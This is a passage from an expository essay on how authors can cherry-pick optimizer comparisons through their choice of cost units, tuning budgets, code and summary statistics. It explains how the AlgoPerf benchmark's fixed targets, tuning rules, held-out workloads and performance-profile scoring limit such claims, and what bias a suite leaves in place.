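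Counting arithmetic operations instead of steps can still miss large differences in running time. On the face pictures, Bolatov and colleagues found that SOAP used 0.3% more operations per training step than AdamW but took 190% longer. Muon used 0.6% more operations and took 104% longer. Both methods split their work into many small matrix operations, which graphics processors handle inefficiently. On the text and molecule models, the matrix methods took only 8% to 52% longer per step than AdamW.

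For language models, Wen and colleagues mainly compared optimizers by the number of tokens they needed. They justify this by citing earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time below 10%. This is reasonable when the gains are large, but their best optimizers had a speedup of only about 1.1 on the 1.2-billion-parameter models, which a 10% longer step would cancel.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored the AlgoPerf entries by steps to the target instead of time. No entry moved by more than one place. The JAX version of Muon rose from tenth to ninth, and single-worker DiLoCo's score rose slightly but it stayed last. These small changes probably understate the effect of the switch, because an entry that ran out of time on a workload still counted as a failure there, even if it would have needed few steps to finish. The entries also used different batch sizes, so their steps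 did not process equal amounts of data.

The choice of unit can matter far more for methods that don't use gradients, which test many candidate changes to the parameters to see which help. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two of them, PolyStep and OpenAI-ES. When both could test the same number of candidates on handwritten digits, OpenAI-ES made 100 times as many updates as PolyStep. Giving them equal numbers of updates instead would let PolyStep test 100 times as many candidates.

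Each of these units is sometimes appropriate. Someone with little data may care about tokens, and someone renting processors cares about hours. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends choosing the unit before picking a winner, which would at least prevent authors from choosing whichever unit favours their method.

### How much tuning, and over what range

The amount of tuning can decide a comparison between optimizers even if each gets the same number of trials. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) bases its experiments on the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Adam, for example, can imitate SGD with momentum if $\varepsilon$ is very large, so a fully tuned Adam should never do worse. If a paper reports that Adam did worse than SGD with momentum, the tuning may have been too limited.

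Choi and colleagues tested this explanation on two earlier studies. Wilson and colleagues (2017) had found that Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp, did worse than SGD at training an image classifier. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate, but when they also tuned momentum and $\varepsilon$, all four optimizers in the comparison had nearly the same test error. They then repeated two tests in which Schneider and colleagues had found that Adam did worse than simpler methods, and Adam did best in both when all its hyperparameters were tuned.

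The settings that made the difference could be far from the defaults. NAdam (Adam with Nesterov momentum) gave the best result on one ImageNet classifier with $\varepsilon$ set to 9,475 instead of the usual 0.00000001. With $\varepsilon$ that large, NAdam almost certainly does little more than SGD with Nesterov momentum.

Few people can search such wide ranges, and Teja S and colleagues asked which optimizer does best when the number of trials is limited. They tested randomly drawn settings on nine problems. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the safest choice at every budget. Versions of SGD were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% at large ones. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters worked better as the budget grew, but on average it still fell 2% to 3% short of tuning only the learning rate.

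This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who recommend tuning everything when tens of runs are possible, but the two groups searched differently. Choi and colleagues chose a separate range of settings for each optimizer and workload after trial runs, which makes a full search much easier. Teja S and colleagues drew settings from the same distributions for every problem, although they had derived them from runs on most of those problems. An author could cite either study to justify a tuning procedure.

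The range of settings searched can change the results even for a single optimizer. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on eight workloads using a narrow range and a broad one that contained it, simulating an author limited to 20 trials. The narrow range gave better results on all eight. On the ViT image classifier, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. Searching different ranges for two optimizers could therefore produce a gap of 1.6 percentage points even if both were AdamW.

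Weak baselines of this kind occur in published work. Wen and colleagues found that several papers on new language-model optimizers had used the same AdamW recipe, originally from GPT-3. By tuning only its learning rate, they made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Many of the new optimizers had been reported to be twice as fast as AdamW, but none that Wen and colleagues tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either, since Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

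Settings tuned for short runs can also be wrong for long ones. Semenov and colleagues tuned SOAP on runs of 2.1 billion tokens and chose 0.999 for its averaging setting $\beta_2$, but they had to raise it to 0.9999 for runs eight times as long.

Kasimbeg and colleagues compared four optimizers, with 100 settings each, on the nine AlgoPerf workloads. Muon won when each workload could have its own setting, but NAdamW won when one setting had to serve all nine. NAdamW also had the highest "retention rate", their term for the share of its score that an optimizer keeps with a shared setting.

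A third optimizer, DiLoCo, had the highest expected score when the author could try five settings or fewer, because only 1% of its settings did badly across the workloads, compared with 70% to 85% for the other three optimizers. DiLoCo's narrow range of learning rates probably explains part of this advantage.

### The same method in different code

The same optimizer can be implemented well or badly. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, a JAX version of Muon came tenth and a PyTorch version came sixth. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one part at a time and traced the difference to Muon's matrix calculations, which the JAX version repeats on all four graphics processors and the PyTorch version splits between them.

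| Framework | Matrix calculations | Hyperparameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | repeated | JAX entry's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | repeated | JAX entry's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | split | JAX entry's | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | split | PyTorch entry's | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | repeated | PyTorch entry's | 0.383 |

Better hyperparameters raised the score by 0.109, which is 79% of the total gain of 0.139. If the hyperparameters change before the calculations are split, they add 0.086, or 62%. Splitting the calculations adds 0.040 with the better hyperparameters but only 0.017 with the others, because a faster step lets a good setting reach the target before time runs out. A new optimizer could therefore beat the weaker version of Muon without beating Muon at its best.

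A small error in the code can look like a weakness of the method, as it did with Schedule-Free AdamW. Batch normalization keeps running statistics of the signals in a network. Schedule-Free AdamW trains with one set of parameters and evaluates another, and its original AlgoPerf entry evaluated the second set with statistics collected for the first. As a result, its accuracy on the ResNet classifier fluctuated. The second version recalculates the statistics for the evaluated parameters, and its ResNet training was stable, though it still missed the standard target. It also changed how the method applies weight decay and averages the parameters, so the corrected statistics may not explain all of its improvement from third place to first among the PyTorch and JAX entries.

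The framework matters too. That second version came first in PyTorch and fifth in JAX. The PyTorch entry reached the targets on both speech workloads, which the JAX entry missed, but missed the targets on language modeling and ViT, which the JAX entry reached. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running time. Comparing a new method in one framework with a rival in another therefore partly compares the frameworks.

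### Mean, median or average rank

An author who reports results on several problems usually wants a single number at the end. Suppose three optimizers take the following numbers of hours to train three networks:

| Optimizer | Small network | Medium network | Large network | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 | 15 | **11.3** | 11 | 2.33 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 40 | 17.0 | **9** | 2.00 |
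| C | 1 | 10 | 30 | 13.7 | 10 | **1.67** |

A has the best mean, B the best median and C the best average rank. The large network affects the mean most because its times are the longest. The median uses only each optimizer's middle result, so B's 40-hour time doesn't affect it. The average rank ignores the size of the gaps, and C is never worse than second. All three summaries are common, and an author could reasonably justify any of them.

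The ranking of optimizers in Bolatov and colleagues' results also depends on how the results are summarized. MARS-M, which combines MARS with Muon, has the most wins, with the best result on two of the four tasks, while SOAP and Muon each had the best result on one. By average rank, MARS-M and Muon tie at 2.5. If one counts only the tasks on which an optimizer beat AdamW by more than chance would explain, Muon leads with two, and MARS-M has one. But by the geometric mean of results relative to AdamW's, Muon is about 3% worse than AdamW, because it did much worse on the face pictures.

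Counting wins can also give great weight to tiny differences. One of MARS-M's two wins was on the Wikipedia text, where its error was 1.8072 bits per character and SOAP's was 1.8073. Each method's results varied by about 0.01 between seeds.

Authors can also choose how to report failed runs. On a set of news sentences, Lion trained normally until step 15,000 and then diverged on two of three seeds, while the third recovered to a perplexity of 91 (lower is better, and AdamW reached 68). The mean over all three was 7,940. Bolatov and colleagues listed Lion as "diverges", but an author could instead have reported the median, the mean or only the run that recovered, and Lion would have looked very different each time.

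Nießl and colleagues compared four ways of combining results for the 13 methods of predicting cancer patients' survival: the mean, the median, the average rank and the number of wins. Replacing the mean with the median produced the largest change from altering a single choice, although the datasets and the accuracy measure mattered more overall.

### How the choices multiply

Each of these choices multiplies the number of ways an author can run a comparison. Of the 288 versions of the survival study, 32 use all 18 datasets and differ only in the accuracy measure (two options), the treatment of failed runs (four) and the way of combining results (four).

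Similarly, an author comparing optimizers might choose between two targets, two units of cost, three tuning budgets and three summary numbers, which makes 36 setups for the same problems. Suppose the new optimizer is exactly as good as its baseline and the author fixed five problems beforehand. With a single setup, the chance of winning all five is 1/32, or about 3%. If the 36 setups gave independent results, the chance of winning all five in at least one of them would be

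$$1-\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{36}\approx 0.68$$

The true chance is lower, because the setups share many of the same training runs and choosing a different summary number doesn't change which method wins on a single problem. But an author who can also pick any five problems from a pool of 20 has 15,504 choices for each setup, or 558,144 combinations in all.

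## How does a standard benchmark suite take the choice away from authors?

In a standard benchmark suite, people other than the author of a new method choose the test problems, write the rules for running and tuning, and decide how to turn the results into a ranking. They make these choices in advance, and every method runs on every problem. The author then has one comparison to report, and can't keep trying combinations until one gives the new method a perfect record, as an author who controlled these choices could.

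How well a standard suite protects against cherry-picking depends on how much it fixes. If it supplies the problems but leaves tuning, hardware and scoring to the authors, they can still make many of the choices that decide which method wins.

### Earlier suites

Since 2009, researchers in black-box optimization have shared a suite called BBOB, a set of 24 test functions included in COCO, a software platform for comparing optimizers. Each function comes in versions with 2 to 40 variables and in many instances. The lowest point is in a different place in each instance, so a method gains little by drifting towards the center of the search box. COCO records how many function evaluations a method needs to reach each of a series of increasingly strict target values, so authors don't have to decide when to stop and compare. But authors still run the software themselves, with settings they chose.

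MIPLIB is a library of integer programs, in which a solver minimizes a linear function and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks on a route. For the 2017 edition, a committee cut 5,721 candidate problems to a collection of 1,065, with a benchmark set of 240 for comparing solvers. The committee wrote down conditions on how varied and balanced the set had to be, both in the structure of the problems and in how solvers performed on them, then solved an integer program to find a selection that met the conditions. Critics can then argue about the written conditions instead of guessing at the committee's motives, although the committee still had to choose the conditions.

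Schneider and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2019 with DeepOBS. Their package contains more than twenty test problems, and they recommend two sets of four, one small and one large. Schmidt and colleagues re-tested fifteen optimizers on these eight problems. The package also supplies results for SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, so authors don't need to run their own baselines and have less chance to weaken them. Authors could still ignore the recommended sets, and they still tuned and ran their own methods.

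Benchopt, an open-source tool from 2022, has no fixed list of problems. Each of its benchmarks consists of an objective to minimize, some datasets and some solvers. Anyone can add to a benchmark or start a new one, which makes Benchopt easier to keep up to date than a fixed suite. An author could add a dataset that favors a new solver, but the other solvers can run on it too, and the older datasets remain available for comparison. Authors still choose which datasets to run, so a claim that a solver is "best on Benchopt" means little unless the reader knows which ones were used.

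### AlgoPerf's workloads

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for neural-network training algorithms, leaves authors fewer choices than any of these. It comes from a working group of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Dahl and colleagues published the design in 2023, and that November MLCommons opened a competition with a $50,000 prize pool. A second round followed in 2026, under revised rules.

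Entrants submit code, and the organizers run it. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organizers computed every result of the first competition on one type of machine with eight graphics processors. An entrant therefore could not repeat an unlucky run or leave out a workload that went badly.

Besides a dataset, a model, a loss function and a target score, each AlgoPerf workload has a time budget. The 2026 round had nine workloads, on a newer machine with four graphics processors:

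| Task | Model | Target on the validation set | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks | DLRM | loss of at most 0.1237 | 2.5 hours |
| MRI reconstruction | U-Net | similarity to the true image of at least 0.724 (1 is perfect) | 0.8 hours |
| Image classification | ResNet-50 | error of at most 22.6% | 13.9 hours |
| Image classification | ViT | error of at most 22.7% | 17.9 hours |
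| Speech recognition | Conformer | word error rate of at most 8.6% | 12.1 hours |
| Speech recognition | DeepSpeech | word error rate of at most 12.0% | 10.3 hours |
| Predicting properties of molecules | graph network | mean average precision of at least 0.281 | 3.1 hours |
| Language modeling | transformer | perplexity of at most 22.3 | 8.9 hours |
| Translation | transformer | BLEU score of at least 30.8 | 4.5 hours |

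The first competition used the same workloads except language modeling. In both rounds, a run is scored by how long it takes to first reach the target, and a run that exhausts its budget gets an infinite time. Dahl and colleagues chose elapsed time because entrants may redefine what a training step does, which would make step counts meaningless. The clock stops during periodic validation checks, and entrants may not schedule calculations during those pauses.

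Entrants may use either JAX or PyTorch, so fixing a workload took more than describing it. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the frameworks' default settings differ in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the two initialize linear layers from different random distributions, and one approximates a common activation function that the other calculates exactly. One routine also made PyTorch twice as fast as JAX on the DeepSpeech workload, until developers wrote a similar one for JAX. After this work, most speed differences between the frameworks in the first competition were within 12%, and neither was faster overall.

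### How the organizers set targets and time budgets

A fixed target prevents authors from stopping the comparison at a moment when their method happens to lead. But if the organizers set targets by judgment, the choice would simply pass from the authors to them. Dahl and colleagues therefore used a procedure, which they applied to each workload in the same way:

1. They took four established optimizers (AdamW, NAdamW and two forms of SGD with momentum) and ran 200 hyperparameter settings of each, using 75% of the workload's time budget.
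2. They picked the run with the best validation result out of all 800.
3. They repeated that optimizer and setting 20 times with new random seeds.
4. They took the median of the 20 results as the target.

The repetition matters because the best of 800 runs is partly due to luck. On the ViT workload, the best run had an error of 22.53%, but the median error of its 20 repetitions was 22.69%, and that median became the target. On ResNet, the median was only slightly higher than the best run, at 22.57% compared with 22.53%.

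NAdamW set the target on five of the eight workloads, SGD with Nesterov momentum on two, and SGD with ordinary momentum on one. Entrants therefore have to match the best of four optimizers on every workload, which no single optimizer was known to do. They get far fewer tuning attempts than the 800 runs that went into each target, but a third more time than the target-setting runs took.

The time budgets involved more judgment. Dahl and colleagues wanted one pass through all eight workloads to take about 100 hours on the benchmark machine, and they divided the time among the workloads using early experiments and published results. Their budgets add up to 116 hours. Before the first competition, the organizers cut both speech budgets by 40%, which brought the total to about 95 hours. They also eased the speech targets slightly, raising the Conformer's target word error rate from 7.8% to 8.6%.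 The 2026 budgets add up to about 74 hours, on faster hardware.

Dahl and colleagues also compared their targets with published results. The ResNet target is lower than the 24.7% error in the paper that introduced the network, but higher than the 20.2% that a later team reached with a better recipe and a budget about 2.7 times as long. So the targets are demanding for the time allowed. An optimizer that can reach a lower final error than NAdamW gets no extra credit for it, because timing stops at the target.

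### What an entrant may change

An entry in the first competition consisted of four functions, and the organizers added a fifth for the 2026 round:

| Function | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Update the parameters | the optimizer's step |
| Set up the optimizer's state | for example, the learning-rate schedule |
| Select data | which training examples go into each batch |
| Set the batch size | one number for each workload |
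| Prepare for evaluation (since 2026) | for example, switching to averaged parameters before a quality check |

The organizers wrote the code for everything else: data loading, the model, the training loop, the quality measures and timing. An entrant therefore cannot pair a new optimizer with an improved network and credit the optimizer with the whole gain.

The line between the training algorithm and the model is not always clear. Dahl and colleagues count anything that could apply to any workload as part of the algorithm. Dropout randomly switches off units during training so that a network relies less on any one of them. Entrants may change its strength in models that already have it, but may not add it to others, because they would need to know the model's design. They may reorder or skip training examples, but may not invent new ways of distorting images, which would be useless for text.

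The rules also forbid any behavior designed for a specific workload. An entry's code has access to the shapes of a model's parameters, which reliably identify the workload. Without this rule, an entrant could write code that detects ResNet-50 and loads the best settings for it, which would amount to unlimited tuning in advance. Dahl and colleagues do allow code to treat types of layer differently, for example by using one update rule for convolutional layers and another for the rest. Entrants may also use any amount of computing time beforehand to look for a single setting, as long as they use it for every workload.

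No list of rules could cover every trick, so the organizers also set up a jury to decide whether doubtful entries respect the spirit of the benchmark. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the jury consider what information the code uses and how. Their rule of thumb is to accept an entry if it would do something reasonable on a new workload without further work by an engineer. The jury has some discretion, but it judges only the code, not whether the results are welcome.

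Batch size is the one exception to the ban. Optimizers store different amounts of data for each parameter, so the largest batch that fits in memory depends on the optimizer as well as the workload. Letting entrants choose their own batch size also means that nobody can pick one that handicaps a rival, as may have happened to Muon in the comparison by Semenov and colleagues.

### Tuning and repeated runs

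AlgoPerf has two sets of tuning rules, each with its own ranking. The external-tuning rules are for users who can run several experiments at once. Entrants submit a range for each hyperparameter, or a list of complete settings, and must use the same range or list for every workload. The organizers try a fixed number of settings on each workload and count only the fastest. Dahl and colleagues proposed 20 settings, and the competition used five.

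Cutting the list from 20 settings to five saved computing time and closed a loophole. With 20 settings, an entrant could include the best one for each of the eight workloads, and so tune for every workload separately without writing any code that recognizes them, but five settings are too few for this.

The self-tuning rules are for users who have one machine and no time for experiments. An entry gets a single run, and any time it spends trying out settings counts as training time. One entry in the first competition ran three settings of NAdamW one after another. Self-tuning entries got three times the external-tuning budget in the first competition and 1.5 times in 2026. The 2026 ranking covers only self-tuning entries.

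The organizers repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds and took the median. In the first competition there were five repetitions, which the organizers call studies. If $t_{ij}$ is the time that setting $i$ needed in study $j$, the entry's time on a workload under external tuning was

$$t=\operatorname*{median}_{j=1,\dots,5}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,5}\;t_{ij}$$

This median is finite only if at least three of the five studies reached the target. Suppose an entry has a 40% chance of reaching a target in any one study. An author who ran five studies and published the best would be able to report success 92% of the time:

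$$1-0.6^5\approx 0.92$$

The chance of at least three successes is 32%. Three entries in the first competition, including the winner, reached the ResNet target in at least one study but got no credit for it.

Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed cutting the number of studies to three, and the 2026 round did so. The cut makes little difference to the unreliable entry in the example, which would succeed in at least two of three studies 35% of the time.

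Dahl and colleagues had also planned to give each workload a validation target for choosing the best setting and a test target for timing it. The organizers dropped the test targets before the competition to keep the evaluation simple, so an entry's best setting and its time now come from the same validation data.

### Held-out workloads

Because the problems in a public suite are fixed, authors can adjust a method until it does well on exactly those. Dahl and colleagues' imaginary researcher did this by testing a thousand ideas on a few workloads. The original design therefore included held-out workloads, which are slightly altered versions of the public ones.

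Dahl and colleagues designed three variants of each of the eight workloads, 24 in all. Some replaced an activation function, some moved or changed a normalization layer, and others altered the number of layers or the scale of the starting parameters. All 24 were public from the start. Once entrants could no longer change their code, the organizers randomly drew the variants that would count, so not even they knew the selection in advance. Entrants could still prepare for all 24 variants, but fitting a method to 32 problems is harder than fitting it to the original eight, and a method that fits all 32 is more likely to work elsewhere.

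Variants also have to be different enough to test something. To check this, Dahl and colleagues ran the same 200 NAdamW settings on the original workload $w$ and on a candidate variant $w'$. Let $h^*(w)$ be the best setting on the original, and let $\text{rank}(w\to w')$ be the number of settings that beat it on the variant. They looked for variants that made this quantity large:

$$\min\{\text{rank}(w\to w'),\;\text{rank}(w'\to w)\}$$

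If it is zero, the best setting for one workload is also the best for the other, so the variant hardly tests whether the tuning carries over. As a rule of thumb, they also required at least one setting to bring the variant within 10% of the original's validation result, since a network that nobody can train isn't a useful test.

Few changes met both conditions. Many changes to the network, and heavier distortion of the training data, made training harder without changing which NAdamW setting was best. For the ResNet and Conformer workloads, Dahl and colleagues found no variant that substantially changed the ranking of settings, so they settled for variants whose best learning rate differed when only the learning rate was changed. The variants are therefore better for detecting optimizers that fail after a small change to the network than for detecting ones whose settings fit only the public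 workloads.

Times on the held-out workloads do not add to an entry's score, but failures subtract from it. An entry gets credit for a public workload only if it meets four conditions:

- It reaches the target on the public workload within the time budget.
- It takes no more than four times as long there as the fastest entry.
- It reaches the target on the matching held-out workload within the time budget.
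- It takes no more than four times as long there as the fastest entry that also trained the public workload.

To save computing time, the organizers of the first competition drew one variant per dataset instead of one per workload. ImageNet and the speech recordings each serve two workloads, so six variants covered eight workloads. For those two datasets, the draw picked variants of ResNet and the Conformer, so ViT and DeepSpeech had none.

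Kasimbeg and colleagues later proposed dropping the held-out workloads, mainly because of their cost, and adding one or two ordinary workloads instead. The 2026 round added language modeling, and Kasimbeg and colleagues mention no held-out workloads in their account of its rules. An extra public workload broadens the test, but I think something is lost because entrants can tune for it before they submit.

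### From times to one score

The organizers now have a time for each entry on each workload, and some of these times are infinite because the entry missed the target. AlgoPerf compares the entries with performance profiles, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002 for comparing optimization software. A mean would be infinite for any entry that missed a single target, and leaving out the missed targets would reward entries for failing on slow workloads.

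The calculation starts with a ratio. If entry $s$ takes time $t_{s,w}$ on workload $w$, its performance ratio is its time divided by the fastest time that any entry achieved there:

$$r_{s,w}=\frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}$$

The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, an entry that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2, and a missed target gives an infinite ratio. The performance profile is the share of the $n$ workloads on which the entry's ratio is at most $\tau$:

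$$\rho_s(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{w: r_{s,w}\le\tau\}\bigr|$$

At $\tau=1$ the profile gives the share of workloads on which the entry was fastest. As $\tau$ grows, the profile rises in steps towards the share on which it reached the target at all. The score is the area under this curve between $\tau=1$ and $\tau=4$, divided by 3 so that an entry that is fastest everywhere scores 1:

$$B_s=\frac{1}{4-1}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau$$

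The score is easier to calculate by hand one workload at a time. A workload with ratio $r\le 4$ raises the profile from $\tau=r$ onwards, which adds a strip of width $4-r$ to the area under it. Each workload therefore earns a credit of $(4-r)/3$, or zero if $r$ is greater than 4, and the score is the average credit over all workloads.

Suppose we run two optimizers, A and B, on four workloads. A takes one hour on each of the first two and misses the target on the others. B takes 1.5 hours on each of the first two and two hours on each of the others, where it is the fastest.

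| Workload | A's time | B's time | A's ratio | B's ratio | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | missed | 2 hours | infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | missed | 2 hours | infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | | | **0.50** | **0.92** |

The area gives the same result. A's profile stays at 0.5 from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=4$, so its score is 0.5. B's profile is 0.5 until $\tau=1.5$ and 1 after that, so its score is $(0.5\times0.5+2.5\times1)/3\approx0.92$.

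A's inventor could truthfully write that A needs a third less time than B wherever both reach the target. But B scores far higher because of A's two failures. A loses a full credit for each failure, while B loses only 0.17 per workload for being 50% slower than A.

The upper limit of 4 determines how much failures count relative to speed. With a limit just above 1, the score would count only first places, and A and B would tie at 0.5. With a very large limit, it would count only successes, and B would approach 1 while A stayed at 0.5. Dahl and colleagues concede that 4 is somewhat arbitrary, but they reason that users will prefer a specialized method that is four times faster on their problem, even if it works on few others. Most entries in the first competition kept their rank when Kasimbeg and colleagues varied the limit.

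Scores of this kind also depend on which other optimizers are entered. Suppose a third optimizer, C, misses the first two targets but reaches each of the others in 0.4 hours. B's ratio on those other workloads rises from 1 to 5, and B loses its credit for both. Its score falls from 0.92 to 0.42, which puts it below A's 0.50, although neither A nor B has changed. Something similar happened on the molecule workload in the first competition, where CASPR Adaptive was so fast that several other optimizers lost their credit.

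Scores from different rounds are therefore not comparable, and Dahl and colleagues ask anyone who reports a score to publish the raw times too. They suggest using the geometric mean of the best entry's times to measure progress from year to year.

### Which claims the rules block

Several of the selective claims that authors could make when they controlled the comparison would fail under AlgoPerf's rules:

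| Claim | How an author could otherwise support it | What prevents it in AlgoPerf |
|---|---|---|
| "The best optimizer for speech recognition" | publish Amos's results on the two speech workloads only | all workloads count towards the score, and a missed target earns nothing |
| "The lowest error of seven optimizers" | stop the plot before Schedule-Free AdamW's rivals lower their learning rates | the organizers set the targets in advance |
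| "More progress per step" | compare SOAP with AdamW by steps, although SOAP's can take almost three times as long | the organizers measure time on one type of machine |
| "Twice as fast as AdamW" | use an old AdamW recipe as the baseline | anyone can enter a better-tuned AdamW |
| "Faster than NAdamW across nine workloads" | tune Muon separately for each one | one range, list or setting has to serve all workloads |
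| "The best on average" | pick whichever of the mean, median or average rank puts the new method first | the scoring formula is the same for everyone |

A benchmark suite protects best against weak baselines when the people who know a method enter it themselves. Each team then tries to make its own method win, and a strong entry becomes the standard that others have to beat. This held only partly in the 2026 round, because members of the working group implemented some of the entries. The well-tuned AdamW entry that came second was intended to be AdEMAMix, so the round included the strongest version of the standard baseline by accident.

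The organizers could also have an interest in the outcome, since some of them develop optimizers. MLCommons therefore barred some entries from winning prize money, including those from the working group's chairs and their employers, but still ranked these entries.

These rules apply only to authors who enter the competition. Others can download AlgoPerf's workloads, test a new optimizer on two of them with their own tuning, and publish the results. Entrants can also quote only the workloads where their optimizer did well, but readers can check the full results of the first competition because MLCommons has published every entry's code, training logs, and time on each workload.

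## How well have standard suites worked, and what bias do they leave?

The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams and found two optimizers that beat well-tuned baselines. In the external-tuning ranking, where each entry could try five settings per workload, Distributed Shampoo scored 0.78 and took about 28% less time than the baseline. In the self-tuning ranking, where each entry got one run per workload, Schedule-Free AdamW took about 8% less time than that ranking's baseline and was the only entry to beat it. Kasimbeg and colleagues also found that the self-tuning Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both trained, although the baseline had five attempts at each.

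CASPR Adaptive saved 24% on average, the third-best figure, but it earned credit on only four of the eight workloads and ranked eighth by score. The average counts a missed target as if the run had succeeded just after the cutoff, so the penalty for failure is small.

In the 2026 round, 13 self-tuning entries ran on nine workloads. The second version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568 but reached only six of the nine targets. The runner-up, which also reached six, was in effect plain AdamW. Together, the 13 entries reached 56 of 117 targets, and none reached the ResNet target.

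The NAdamW baseline from the first competition came fourth, ahead of Muon, Lion and the entry that used AdEMAMix as intended. An inventor who controlled the comparison would be unlikely to publish this ranking. The ranking doesn't prove that these optimizers are worse than NAdamW, because each entry had one setting for all nine workloads, and a better setting explained most of the gap between the two Muon entries.

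### Does the winner depend on the workloads?

Kasimbeg and colleagues removed each of the eight workloads from the first competition in turn and recalculated both rankings. The winner changed in only one of the 16 new rankings. Without the molecule workload, Schedule-Free AdamW overtook Distributed Shampoo on the external-tuning list, by 0.81 to 0.77. Further down the list, single workloads mattered more:

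| Entry (external tuning) | Rank on all eight | Best rank with one workload removed | Worst rank with one workload removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 1 | 1 | 2 (molecules) |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 2 | 1 (molecules) | 3 (Conformer) |
| Generalized Adam | 3 | 2 (Conformer) | 6 (ResNet) |
| Baseline | 6 | 5 (ResNet) | 8 (ad clicks) |
| Amos | 7 | 5 (ad clicks) | 9 (Conformer) |
| CASPR Adaptive | 8 | 6 (Conformer) | 9 (DeepSpeech) |

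By the same check on the published 2026 times, removing DeepSpeech would put the accidental AdamW entry first, and removing the Conformer would put the older PyTorch version of Schedule-Free AdamW narrowly ahead of the newer one. Removing any one of the other seven workloads would not change the winner.

Removing one workload is a mild test because at least seven remain. The original design also included a "qualification set" of three workloads (ad clicks, molecules and translation) for a quick first screening, which takes about a fifth of the total time budget. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that this set helps to identify weak entries but that the rankings can change substantially. Based on the published times, Schedule-Free AdamW would win on the qualification set with a score of about 0.84 to Distributed Shampoo's 0.79, CASPR Adaptive would rise from eighth to fifth, and Amos would fall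 from seventh to tenth.

There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight workloads. Scoring the 11 external-tuning entries on each set, without the held-out workloads, gives five different winners:

| Entry | Sets of three workloads on which it comes first |
|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 22 |
| Generalized Adam | 15 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 13 |
| CASPR Adaptive | 5 |
| Amos | 1 |

All 15 of the workload sets that Generalized Adam wins include ResNet, which no other entry trained reliably. An author who can pick three AlgoPerf workloads therefore has as many possible winners as one who picks a single workload. The published times have only two decimals, so a few close results could be reversed.

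Eight or nine varied workloads seem to be enough to identify the top one or two entries, while three are not. Eight or nine are probably still too few to rank the middle entries, since Gusev and Zaytsev typically needed at least 11 datasets to reproduce a full ranking reliably. A suite can also contain workloads that don't help distinguish the entries, as in 2026, when no entry reached the ResNet target.

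The winner's stability in the first competition also depended partly on the held-out workloads. When Kasimbeg and colleagues ignored them, only Amos and CASPR Adaptive swapped places. But the top two scores became nearly equal, at about 0.78 and 0.77, because Schedule-Free AdamW regained the credit for molecules that it had lost by being too slow on the held-out version. With scores that close, removing one more workload could put either entry first.

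### The committee's own bias

A suite moves the choice of problems from many authors to one committee, but the benchmark lottery continues. AlgoPerf had no decoder-only language model, the type behind today's chatbots, until version 1 in 2026. An optimizer that excelled only at training such models therefore could not have shown that strength on AlgoPerf in its first three years. In 2025, Kasimbeg and colleagues suggested adding language models or diffusion models, and version 1 added a language model but no diffusion model.

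The usual reply is that a committee, unlike an author, can't choose the problems after seeing the results. But every paper that uses the committee's suite shares the same bias, whereas authors who each choose problems that favor their own methods have different biases, which a reader who compares papers may notice.

In the 2026 results, the choice of workloads may have unintentionally favored PyTorch entries. Only PyTorch entries reached either speech target, and only JAX entries reached the ViT target. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the PyTorch entries' average time per step was 16% to 30% of that of the JAX baseline, NAdamW, on the two speech workloads and 169% to 187% on ViT. The entries chose their own batch sizes, which may explain part of the difference. The suite has two speech workloads and only one ViT, and the top three entries were all in PyTorch. A suite with two ViTs and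 one speech workload might have put JAX entries at the top.

Another objection, from Dehghani and colleagues, is that averaging over a suite favors well-rounded models over ones that do very well on a single task, which may not be what a specialist wants. AlgoPerf favors well-rounded methods even more strongly, because a missed target earns nothing.

The 2026 ranking is a poor guide for someone who trains only language models. Eleven of the 13 entries reached the language-modeling target, and the two that missed it were PyTorch versions of Schedule-Free AdamW, including the overall winner. DiLoCo, which came last overall, reached it. The older JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW also reached it and tied for the fastest time, so the method itself can reach the target. The JAX version came seventh overall, but it would win easily if only the three transformer workloads (language modeling, translation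 and ViT) counted.

Specialists can use the published times to rank optimizers on only the workloads that resemble theirs. This is sensible, but it leaves them with few workloads, and rankings based on three workloads are unstable. AlgoPerf's language model is also small enough to train in under nine hours on four GPUs, and an optimizer's lead on it may shrink with larger models, as Wen and colleagues found for Muon and its relatives.

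### Entrants who know the test

Entrants can adapt their methods to a suite they have seen. AlgoPerf's main defense against this was its held-out workloads. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them, but acknowledge that the workloads' effect is hard to measure because having them may have discouraged entrants from overfitting.

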